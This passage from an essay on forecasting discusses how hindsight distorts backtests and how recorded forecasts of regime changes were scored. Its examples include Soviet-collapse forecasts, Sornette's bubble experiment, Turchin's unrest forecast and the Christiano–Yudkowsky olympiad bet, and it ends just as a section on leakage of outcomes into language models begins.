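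Before his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had described the experiment with the Gurkhas in his post *Hindsight bias*, though he credited the wrong paper. Yet both of his challenges to Hanson in 2008 concerned events whose outcomes everyone in the debate already knew.

### Choosing what to measure after the event

A backtest withholds later data from the model, but the analyst still knows what happened when she decides what to put into it.

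Hindsight can affect a test through the choice of variables, even when all the data date from before the event. Suppose a researcher tests a model of financial crises on 2008, using only data up to 2006. She includes house prices and mortgage debt because we now know they mattered. In 2005 many economists were more worried about the US trade deficit, which they thought might end in a collapse of the dollar, but the dollar rose in the autumn of 2008. If she leaves out the trade deficit, she removes a false alarm that a careful forecaster in 2006 might well have raised.

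Fischhoff's students did something similar when they changed their minds about which facts in the passage were relevant. Like them, an analyst can make the outcome look predictable without trying to.

The same problem affects start dates and categories. François Meyer picked his four upswings in history when he already knew about the Industrial Revolution, and they made a much neater pattern than Hanson's transitions. Category labels can even include information about the outcome. The committee that dates US recessions announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. If an analyst ends her data in June 2008 but labels the last six months as a recession, she gives the model information that nobody had in June.

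She can reduce the problem by choosing variables by a rule that someone could have followed at the time, such as using every series in a standard database of 2006. She could also ask a colleague who doesn't know which country had the crisis to choose them. "Consider the opposite" suggests also picking two or three crises that people feared but that never came, and including the variables that would have mattered for those.

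### Picking cases because they changed

Researchers who study regime changes tend to look for records that contain one, so finding a warning sign in most of those records is not enough to show that the sign predicts such changes.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings compare this with a Californian criminal trial in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. The court convicted a man who matched it, but the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. If the chance is 1 in 12 million and 24 million people could have been there, an average of two will match by accident. The instructor's figure was the probability that an innocent person would match, which is different from the probability that a person who matches is innocent.

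To see whether historical records can mislead researchers in the same way, they simulated a population with these rates of birth and death:

b(n) = K n² / (n² + h²)

d(n) = e n + a

Here n is the number of individuals and K, h, e and a are constants. When n is small, births are roughly proportional to the square of n, but deaths never fall below the constant a. A population below a certain threshold therefore dies out, while one above it tends to return to its usual size.

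Boettiger and Hastings kept all the constants fixed, so nothing was pushing the population towards a tipping point. A long run of bad luck could still carry it below the threshold, and did in 266 runs. (The preprint gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.) They took the 500 observations before each collapse and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window, as researchers do when looking for slowing recovery.

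They measured the trend in each statistic with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of observations in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Many of the populations that collapsed had much higher values of τ than those that survived, although the same equations produced both. A researcher who had data only on the collapsed populations would have concluded that they had been losing stability.

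A population can fall below the threshold by chance only if it moves a long way from its usual size in a short time. During that movement, each value is close to the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises the variance. If the movement fills enough of the last window, both statistics appear to rise.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the sign would mislead a forecaster, even though these populations did collapse. When the sign appears, such a population will still probably recover, because it is being pulled strongly back towards its usual size. The researcher can't simply cut the final movement from the data, because she doesn't know exactly where it begins, and cutting too early would also remove the signal from populations that really were losing stability.

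They also fitted an equation for a system that approaches a threshold gradually. It gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, because it responds to a more specific pattern than any rise in variance or autocorrelation. They do not claim it is immune to the problem. The safest course is an experiment with many copies of the system, in which researchers count both the copies that survive and those that collapse.

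Share-price data show why tests of a warning sign should include cases where no crash followed. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability in share prices rose before every known crash in its data. Variability also rose strongly seven times without a crash following. If there were four crashes, a crash followed only 4 of the 11 rises.

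*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares honeybee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived. In the researchers' models, recovery slows as a colony approaches a threshold, so the warning signs should exist in principle. Temperature records from real hives showed trends that looked like slowing recovery, but these barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, but still a weak one. If the researchers had looked only at the colonies that died, they might have concluded that the warning signs worked.

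Some systems are even less suited to this kind of test. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identify classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs but never shift suddenly.

### Using figures that nobody had

Statistical agencies revise official figures after first publishing them. On 30 April 2008, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter. In July 2011, it put the rate for that quarter at −1.8 per cent. Suppose an analyst tests a rule that warns of a crisis when the economy shrinks. With the 2011 figures, the rule gives a warning in the first quarter of 2008, months before the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, but with the figures available at the time it gives no warning.

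The error was larger at the worst point of the recession. In January 2009 the bureau estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011 it had revised the estimate to 8.9 per cent. These rates correspond to falls of about 1 per cent and 2.3 per cent over the quarter.

A backtest can use even an unrevised figure too early. The first estimate for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2008 came out a month later, so a model meant to forecast from 31 March should not use it.

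An analyst can also introduce later information herself, by smoothing. Suppose that the bakery owner replaces each month's sales with the average of five months, from two months before to two months after. In month 29 she sold about 258 loaves. The average for that month covers months 27 to 31:

(254 + 256 + 258 + 260 + 157) / 5 = 237

The smoothed figure for month 30 is about 218. The smoothing has moved part of the fall in month 31 into earlier months, so her sales now seem to fall for two months before the rival opens, as if customers had begun to leave early. Averaging only the current month and earlier ones would avoid this.

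For US economic data there is a practical remedy, because the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps the figures as they stood at successive dates. Population estimates for the distant past have no such remedy, because historians made all of them long after the events. (A language model adds a different difficulty, since it may have read about the outcome during training.)

### Reporting the best of many models

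The first section gave the example of ten unsound models, one of which would probably fit a past crisis by luck. Exactly the same problem arises in finance. Investors often judge a trading rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. A ratio of 1 over several years looks good to most investors.

A worthless rule has a true ratio of 0, but its measured ratio varies by chance. Over y years, the standard deviation of the measured ratio is about 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years. If an analyst tests N independent worthless rules, the best of them will on average have a ratio of about

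[(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that lies above a share p of all values, e is 2.718, and γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. For 45 rules, the two Φ⁻¹ values are 2.01 and 2.40, so the numerator is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 = 2.24. Dividing this by the square root of 5, which is also 2.24, gives an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1 for the best of 45 worthless rules tested on five years of data.

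David Bailey and three co-authors made this calculation in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014). They argued that investors can learn little from a backtest unless they also know how many rules the analyst tried. Computers make it easy to try more than 45 rules. With 1,000, the best would show a ratio of about 1.5 in the backtest, even though its expected ratio on new data is 0. The analyst would need more than ten years of data to bring the backtest ratio down to 1.

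Regime changes are so rare that the analyst can't just wait for more data. Suppose that a worthless rule gives a warning in one year out of ten, at random. The probability that it gives a warning in the year before all three of three past breaks is 1 in 1,000, so a rule that does this looks impressive. But ten variables, ten thresholds for each and seven time lags make 700 rules. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would catch all three breaks by luck is about 50 per cent. Many of the rules would give similar warnings, which makes the true chance lower but also hard to calculate.

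Holding back some data for a final test helps only if the analyst uses that data once. If the model fails and she adjusts and retests it, she is gradually fitting it to the held-back data too. Any count of the models tested should also include those that other people tried. A researcher who reads that interest rates predicted past recessions, and then builds a model with them, has benefited from other people's failures with other variables even if she tests only one model herself.

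### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence counts for more when someone predicts it than when someone builds a theory to fit it, which they call accommodation.

John Maynard Keynes, in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On this view, support is a relation between a theory and the evidence, so it does not depend on when someone thought of the theory. Suppose two chemists arrive at the same theory, but only one had already seen the results of an experiment. It would be odd to tell that chemist that the theory is not well supported and tell the other that it is, when the evidence is the same.

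The opposing view goes back at least to William Whewell in the nineteenth century. Its supporters say that someone who predicts evidence risks being wrong, while a fit with known evidence is no surprise because people can always find some theory that fits. Their favourite example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who left gaps in his periodic table and in 1871 described the elements that should fill them. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875 and scandium in 1879, and both closely matched his descriptions. The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in 1988 that these two discoveries did more to convince scientists than the sixty or so elements that the table already accommodated.

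Eric Scerri and John Worrall disputed this history in 2001. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, but the citation does not mention his predictions, and he shared the medal with Lothar Meyer, who was not known for making any. The case may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Mendeleev's table was simple compared with the number of facts it organised, so it was already hard to dismiss as adjusted to fit them.

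Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober took a middle position in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A model overfits when it fits the accidents in a set of data along with the pattern. Models with more adjustable parameters overfit more easily, and overfitting makes their predictions worse. A scientist who builds a theory from half of the data and correctly predicts the other half probably didn't overfit. If another scientist builds a theory from all of the data, a good fit alone doesn't show whether she overfitted.

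So they agree with Keynes that timing has no value in itself, but they think it is often a useful clue to how someone built a theory. The clue becomes unnecessary if we can check directly. One way is to penalise complexity, as in a method developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = ln L − k

L is the probability that the best version of the model gives to the observed data, and k is the number of adjustable constants. Suppose the bakery owner fits a straight line to her 24 monthly figures. The line has three constants, for the starting level, the slope and the scatter, and its ln L is −40. A wavy curve with eight constants fits better, with an ln L of −37. The line scores −40 − 3 = −43 and the curve scores −37 − 8 = −45, so she should expect the line to predict better. Hitchcock and Sober think that when a scientist uses all the data and allows for complexity in this way, her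 theory may deserve as much trust as one that made a successful prediction, or more, because she had more data.

Their argument is convincing for ordinary data, but it covers only part of the problem with regime changes. Akaike's score estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same process. The owner's line was not overfitted and correctly predicted six months of sales, but it failed when the rival opened. A backtest of a regime change also involves choices that are not captured by any formula, such as the decision to consider competitors at all. We can count a model's eight constants, but we usually can't tell how many other models its author would have considered if she had not known the outcome. For regime changes, then, the date of a forecast gives information that is hard to get otherwise.

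### When a retrodiction is still informative

In November 1915, Albert Einstein used his new theory of gravity to calculate the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's theory gave that figure. He knew it in advance, but nothing in the theory could be adjusted to produce it.

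In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, which also gives 43 seconds for Mercury's orbit. He chose that exponent to get 43, and could have chosen another if the orbit had turned by 20 seconds or 80. His retrodiction was therefore almost no evidence for his proposal, while Einstein's retrodiction of the same number was strong evidence for his theory. Within ten years, better calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out Hall's exponent.

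Models of regime changes usually leave an analyst much to adjust. She can still check how easily her model succeeds by running it on periods that no break followed. Suppose it gives a warning before 8 of 10 past breaks, and she then runs it unchanged on 100 quiet periods. If it gives a warning in 40 of them, a warning is only twice as likely before a break as at other times. If breaks follow 1 period in 50, a warning then raises the chance of a break from 2 per cent to about 4. If it gives a warning in only 4 of the quiet periods, the chance rises to about 29 per cent.

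These figures still depend on whether the quiet periods were chosen fairly and whether she adjusted the method to fit them. Someone else could choose the periods and hide from her which ones ended in a break. She would then have to say where the method gives a warning before learning the answers, which would remove much of the advantage of hindsight even though all the events are in the past.

The bakery owner could do something similar with the model she built in month 36. In that model, a rival across the street takes 40 per cent of a bakery's trade, but so far the model has only fitted the sales she used to estimate that figure. She could keep the figure fixed and apply it to twenty other streets where a second bakery had opened, using sales data she had never seen. If the first bakery's sales fell by about 40 per cent on most of those streets, she would have good evidence about what follows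 the arrival of a rival, although she still wouldn't know when the next one would come.

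## Forecasts of regime changes recorded in advance

A forecaster who records a prediction in advance cannot fit it to the outcome. But hindsight can still affect the test, because people can decide afterwards what the prediction meant, what would have counted as success, and which of their predictions to mention.

### What a forecaster has to write down

To close off those choices, she needs to record:

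- the exact wording, in a form that she cannot change later;
- the date by which the event has to happen;
- a probability;
- the rule for scoring the result;
- every other forecast she made with the same method, including the failures.

Suppose that in month 24 the bakery owner had written, "There is a 20 per cent chance that a second bakery opens on this street by the end of month 36." Anyone could have scored that forecast. If the owner had instead written, "Competition may hurt my business one day," that would also have looked right in month 31, but no number of years without competition could have proved it wrong.

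A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability she gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good. Her forecast scores 0.64 if a rival opens and 0.04 if none does. If she really believes the chance is 20 per cent, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Writing down 50 per cent would give her 0.25 whatever happened, and writing down zero would give her an expected 0.20. She therefore does best by stating what she believes.

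The Brier score is a poor guide to forecasts of rare breaks. If a break comes in one year out of fifty, a forecaster who gives it a 2 per cent chance every year averages 0.0196, only slightly better than the 0.0200 of one who always calls it impossible. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the second forecaster scores minus infinity when the break comes. This score also fits Bayes' rule, by which an outcome doubles the odds in favour of a forecaster who gave it twice the probability that another did.

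### Moving forward one step at a time

Forecasts recorded in advance can take decades to check when they concern large breaks, so researchers often backtest a model step by step instead, as Roodman did with world output. They refit the model after each past observation and forecast the next one, which gives them many forecasts they can check immediately.

Suppose the bakery owner fits a line to her first 12 months, forecasts month 13, and continues to month 31. If the first 18 forecasts are each within three loaves and the last is wrong by 105, her average error is at most about 8 loaves. This small average hides the large error in month 31, the only month in which the regime changed. She should report the errors around breaks separately, although one break gives her only one case.

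Hindsight can also affect an analyst's choice of equation, variables and starting date, even with refitting at each step. Recording a forecast in advance prevents this, but few such forecasts of major breaks exist, and most of them lack at least one item on the list.

### Three forecasts of the Soviet collapse

In 1980, the American sociologist Randall Collins applied to the Soviet Union a theory of geopolitics he had worked out two years earlier. Brzechczyn describes the theory in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish comparison of two forecasts of the end of communism. According to the theory, states tend to expand if they have more people and wealth than their rivals, or if they have few neighbours and borders that are easy to defend. States surrounded by enemies tend to break up. An empire also breaks up if holding its territory costs more than it can afford.

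Russia had long had the advantage of position. By expanding, it lost that advantage and came to face rivals on several sides. Collins's figures for the 1970s also showed it short of resources:

| | Soviet Union and allies | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 478 | 493 | 960 |
| Output (billions of dollars) | 1,027 | 3,815 | – |

He concluded that the Soviet Union would eventually split into smaller states. The break-up would begin only with a military defeat or a political crisis, but would then speed up. He expected it to follow the borders of the Soviet republics, which already had their own governments on paper and could become real states if the centre weakened.

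Collins was right about the direction and much of the aftermath, as the Soviet Union did split into fifteen states along those borders in 1991. But he was wrong about the date, since, as Brzechczyn quotes him, he placed the long fragmentation in the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries.

The mechanism Collins proposed is harder to judge. Collins thought that Soviet control of the population worked well, and that strong separatist movements would appear only after the central state had weakened. Military costs did strain the Soviet economy, and the central government relaxed its control before the republics left. But the same events fit other explanations, including Kuran's.

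Kuran and Collins debated whether abrupt political change can be predicted in the *American Journal of Sociology* in May 1995. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that it can't be, because people conceal their preferences. Collins replied that his own forecast proved that someone with the right theory and accurate data can make such predictions. The sociologist Edward Tiryakian, in *Re: collapse*, a message to an academic mailing list that year, suggested that anyone who checked what Collins had written before 1990 might question how much of a prediction it was. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, answered that Collins had certainly made the prediction, but that its success might have been luck.

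Collins gave the forecast in lectures at Yale and elsewhere in 1980, but it did not appear in print until 1986. Even the printed version came well before the Soviet collapse, so hindsight cannot explain it. Yet he missed the date by decades, and Kuran's theory implies that outsiders will get the timing wrong. Slow geopolitical strain could make a collapse likely in the long run, while hidden opinions determined the year it happened.

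Other scholars besides Collins made such forecasts. In 1979 and 1980 the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak set out a theory in which the rulers of socialist states keep extending their control until citizens revolt. Each revolt fails but wins concessions, and the next has wider support. Eventually one is so large that the rulers have to begin with concessions rather than repression. Nowak developed the forecast in a 1982 pamphlet, while the Polish government held him in an internment camp. Vice's *US power will decline under Trump says futurist who predicted Soviet collapse* reports that in 1980 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung also forecast the end of the Soviet empire, based on a comparison of ten historical empires.

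| Forecaster | Expected timing | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | twenty-first and twenty-second centuries | geopolitical overextension |
| Nowak | gradual, through repeated revolts | conflict between rulers and citizens |
| Galtung | within ten years of 1980 | several contradictions that reinforce one another |

Galtung's date was by far the most accurate. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell within the ten years he predicted, and the Soviet Union lasted about one year longer. Nowak's mechanism matches events in Poland well. The government there negotiated with the opposition in 1989 before it lost power, though Nowak had expected the state's control to fade gradually.

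All three theories implied that the system would end, so its end gives almost no reason to prefer one of them to the others. To choose between them, we would need cases where they imply different outcomes, such as an empire that was overextended but had contented citizens. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* similarly treats a theorist's forecasting record as useful evidence about how far to trust her next forecast, but as little evidence about whether her theory is true.

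We would also need the failed forecasts. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and it did. He was seven years early, a much smaller error than Collins's, but people remember him less often as a successful forecaster. Collins himself later forecast a crisis of capitalism caused by technological unemployment. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* classifies this forecast as a warning rather than a prediction. There may be good reasons for this, but reclassifying a forecast before its date removes a possible failure from the forecaster's record.

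### Sealed forecasts of financial bubbles

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, were stricter about fixing the wording of forecasts in advance. In November 2009 they began the Financial Bubble Experiment, a public test of whether they could recognise a bubble before it ended and predict roughly when it would end.

In Sornette's model, investors copy one another, and rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. The price p follows

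ln p = A + (T − t)^m [B + C cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

Here t is the date, T is the most likely end of the bubble, and the other letters are constants. If B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, the price climbs more and more steeply as T approaches. The cosine adds oscillations that get shorter, because T − t shrinks by the same factor, e^(2π/ω), during each one. If ω is 9, that factor is almost exactly 2, so a peak 16 months before T is followed by others about 8, 4 and 2 months before T.

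Like the population equation of 1960, the fitted curve includes the date, T, on which it must stop applying. A bubble can end before T, and it can end with a plateau or slower growth, so Sornette does not treat T as the certain date of a crash.

The model has seven adjustable constants, so a good fit to a past bubble is weak evidence for it. The team therefore made forecasts, but kept them secret for about six months in case traders reacted to them. To prove that they had not altered the forecast files, they published a digital fingerprint of each one at the start, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string.

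A fingerprint proves that a file is old, but it doesn't rule out that the forecaster sealed other files too. A dishonest forecaster could seal twelve files, each naming a different month, and later open only the one that turned out to be right. The team guarded against this by announcing each batch publicly and committing to open it on a stated date.

The first batch covered a Brazilian share index, an index of European corporate bonds, cotton and gold. Gold shows why the scoring rule matters. It peaked at a little over $1,200 an ounce in early December 2009 and had fallen by more than a tenth by February. It then recovered, set a new record in May 2010 and reached about $1,900 in September 2011. If any clear halt in an accelerating rise counts as the end of a bubble, a gold bubble ended in December, but anyone who sold because they thought the long rise was over would have missed a large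 gain.

Forecasts can also succeed by luck. Any price has a highest point in any six months. If peaks are equally likely in every month, a forecaster with no skill who names a two-month window for that peak will be right a third of the time. With four unrelated assets, her chance of at least two hits is about 41 per cent. The experiment's design deals well with hindsight, but four forecasts cannot establish skill. Even a long run of correct forecasts would not show whether copying among investors had caused the peaks.

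### A forecast of American unrest

In February 2010 the journal *Nature* published a short letter from Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to the mathematical study of history. He pointed to stagnant wages, a growing gap between rich and poor, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt in the United States. He wrote that such trends had often preceded political instability. American unrest had also peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

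His theory treats political stress roughly as a product of three pressures: the discontent of ordinary people, competition among the elite for too few positions, and the weakness of the state's finances. Because the theory multiplies them, moderate increases in all three can have a large effect. If each rises by half, the product becomes about 3.4 times as large.

In a 2020 assessment in *PLOS ONE*, Turchin and Andrey Korotayev used an international database of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased greatly during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries. Mass protests also broke out in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

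Turchin predicted the direction correctly, and his date was impressively close for a forecast made ten years ahead. But his letter gave no probability and did not define how much unrest would count or which years "around 2020" covered. He also wrote that societies can avert such crises, so he could have explained a calm decade too. He and Korotayev chose the measure of success after most of the decade had passed, and they were judging Turchin's own forecast. Their database relies on newspaper reports, so changes in what newspapers cover can look like changes in unrest.

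Critics have also questioned the fifty-year rhythm. Turchin's own history of American violence shows no peak around 1820, when a fifty-year cycle should have produced one. Counting that date, the pattern had held three times out of four, and three peaks are little evidence for a cycle. Many historians distrust the whole approach, because turning two centuries of wages, elites and riots into comparable numbers requires judgements that can determine the result.

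The rise in Western Europe also raises doubts about the mechanism. If unrest grew in many countries at once, a shared cause could explain it better than an American cycle. Debt, inequality and competition for elite jobs might be shared causes, which would support the rest of Turchin's theory, but so might social media or the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. He could reply that events such as the pandemic and Floyd's murder only triggered pressures that already existed. This is plausible, but almost any trigger would then have fitted his explanation.

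### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a series of written discussions with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually. Christiano had predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at about its usual pace until a powerful AI abruptly ended the world as we know it.

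Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky observed that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines where they could. He also thought it was too easy to call progress smooth afterwards, since someone can always find a straight-line graph once they know which graph to draw. Christiano replied that someone who expects smooth progress should then give higher odds than Yudkowsky to particular trends continuing, and he offered to bet on any of them. He wanted predictions on the record so that in five years they would not both claim in hindsight that events supported their own view.

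Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano at first gave an AI about a 1 per cent chance of winning gold by 2024. He soon raised this to 2 per cent, and gave less than 4 per cent for the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano moved to 8 per cent after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

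*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would reach gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano separately forecast a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and he defined that problem in advance so that it could not be chosen afterwards. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Otherwise it would be problem 6.

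In July 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded the solutions but did not check the system or how Google DeepMind had run it. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement of a similar result, achieved without tools or internet access. The software developer Simon Willison noted that both systems had solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6.

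Christiano therefore lost on gold but not on the hardest problem. His rule for choosing the hardest problem had mattered in 2024, when an earlier DeepMind system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the rule made problem 3 the hardest. The system had also needed two to three days of computation. Someone who defined "hardest" after seeing the results could easily have chosen problem 6 and concluded that the system had solved the hardest problem.

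These terms still left the deadline unclear. In the discussion both men had sometimes said "by the end of 2025", but the later terms required an AI built before that year's contest. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued for the later, more precise version. The systems met both versions, and he confirmed that he had lost.

### How much one medal can show

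Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano would have needed nearly eight such results to balance one win for Yudkowsky, which is fair because a forecaster who calls something very unlikely expects to be right most of the time.

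But the comparison only ranks these two forecasts, and both men thought gold would probably not happen. Their Brier scores, 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, are worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored. When Christiano published the terms, the chance stood at 58 per cent on a play-money prediction market, and one commenter bet it down to 40 per cent. By the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 40 per cent beats Yudkowsky's by more than Yudkowsky's beats Christiano's.

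The event is even weaker evidence about whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt, because many people with no view on that question expected gold. One commenter said he would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent. Christiano called the forecast mainly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so his reasons for expecting smooth progress in crowded industries hardly applied.

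Christiano nevertheless said in advance how he would change his mind. A win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to about 50 per cent. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3. The figures were rough guesses, but writing them down made it harder for him to explain the result away. Another commenter thought it more reasonable to adjust the two men's credibility by a factor of 1.05 than by 2, since neither had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed that observers need not use the larger factor.

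The path to gold fits both the gradualist view and the opposing one. In 2024 DeepMind's system scored 28 points, one below that year's threshold for gold, and its successor reached gold a year later. A gradualist can point to the progression from silver to gold, but an opponent can answer that the method changed abruptly. The 2024 system relied on experts to translate the problems into a formal language, while the 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The two men had discussed the question as one about automated theorem-proving, so neither deserves much credit for predicting the method.

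A better test would use many questions on which the two views differ. Christiano calculated that if he gave each of eight events a 4 per cent chance, Yudkowsky gave each 12 per cent, and none happened, the odds would shift by a factor of 2 in Christiano's favour. Their sharpest disagreement was about rapid economic growth before the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano offered a probability of more than 25 per cent for four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet against this before 2045 unless the world ended, which would prevent him from collecting.

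### Scoring a debate fifteen years later

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky lacked such terms, and the reviewer who scored it in 2023 had to supply them. He looked for claims in some 700 pages, kept mostly those that one of the men had repeated, and asked which man's readers the following years would have surprised more. He reached a clear verdict on these:

| Claim at issue | Reviewer's verdict |
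|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, was a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, who rejected it |
| AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems would find it hard to exchange what they had learned | Hanson, who disagreed |
| Improvements to one AI would be hard to transfer to another | Hanson, who disagreed |
| Better algorithms would matter more than computing power | Hanson, who disagreed |

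If every row counts equally, Hanson wins three to two. Reversing the third verdict, which some commenters disputed, would make Yudkowsky the winner. The rows are also not independent, because the third and fourth concern nearly the same question. The reviewer reasonably gave extra weight to computing power and little to brain copies, but he chose these weights when he already knew how AI had developed.

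He thought other claims too vague to score. Hanson had expected the accumulated knowledge of human civilisation to matter greatly to AI, and Yudkowsky had expected good design to make much of it unnecessary. A Go program that learned without any human games supports Yudkowsky's view, while language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, support Hanson's. Who was closer depends on which example of AI one considers more important.

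Memory was a further problem. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing to Hanson that people can design cars without a special brain region for it, which suggested that simple systems would learn many skills. The reviewer searched the debate for the relevant words and found similar arguments but not this one. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere or misremembered, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did.

The exercise was still useful because it showed that both men had been badly wrong about something and gave readers quotations to check. It covers far more of their disagreement than the olympiad bet does, but its conclusion about who forecast better is much less certain than the result of the bet.

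### Grading a scenario and a panel

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop until it takes over AI research in 2027. Two of its writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, checked the part about 2025 in "Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions", published in February 2026 and updated in July. In the original grading, they found that measurable progress had been slower than in the scenario, but that most of the events it described had happened roughly on schedule.

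One can grade a numerical prediction in a scenario by comparing the actual pace of change with the predicted pace. If the scenario has a test score rising from 20 to 60 in a year and it actually rises to 50, progress was 30 points instead of 40, or 75 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for 24 months after the start would happen after 32 months. This is more informative than calling the prediction a miss, because it shows that the direction was right but the predicted timing was too early.

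However, the adjusted date is based on the assumption that the pace will stay the same, while in the scenario it increases when AI systems begin to do much of the research. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about existing trends continuing, so their accuracy is little evidence about the break the writers expect later or the feedback that is supposed to cause it. A scenario also describes a single path without giving a probability for each step, so a grader cannot tell whether a wrong prediction was one the writers were confident in or an unlikely detail they included to make the story concrete.

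In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament that collected probabilities from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament covered AI and several other subjects, and in 2025 the institute compared the forecasts with the results so far. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

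One of the questions was when an AI would win gold at the olympiad. The specialists thought a win by 2025 about as unlikely as Christiano did, and the superforecasters thought it even less likely. The superforecasters had earned their good records mainly on questions about politics and economics over a year or so, where things mostly stay the same and cautious forecasters do well. Most of them did expect an AI to win gold eventually, so their error was about the date. Since the questions were about when AI would reach particular levels, rather than how, the answers cannot show whether anyone foresaw the methods used.

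## Testing language models on past events

Researchers who can't wait for new breaks would like a forecaster that has no information about how thousands of past events ended, so they can test it on those events. They can put as many questions as they like to a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and can choose which documents to give it. But its training text usually runs to within a year or so of its release, so an event from five years ago is probably in that text, along with much of what people have since written about it.

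Training stores this information in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A researcher who leaves later documents out of her question still can't remove what the model learned from them. This is a form of outcome leakage, in which knowledge of the outcome gets into a test meant to exclude it.

### Answers in the training text

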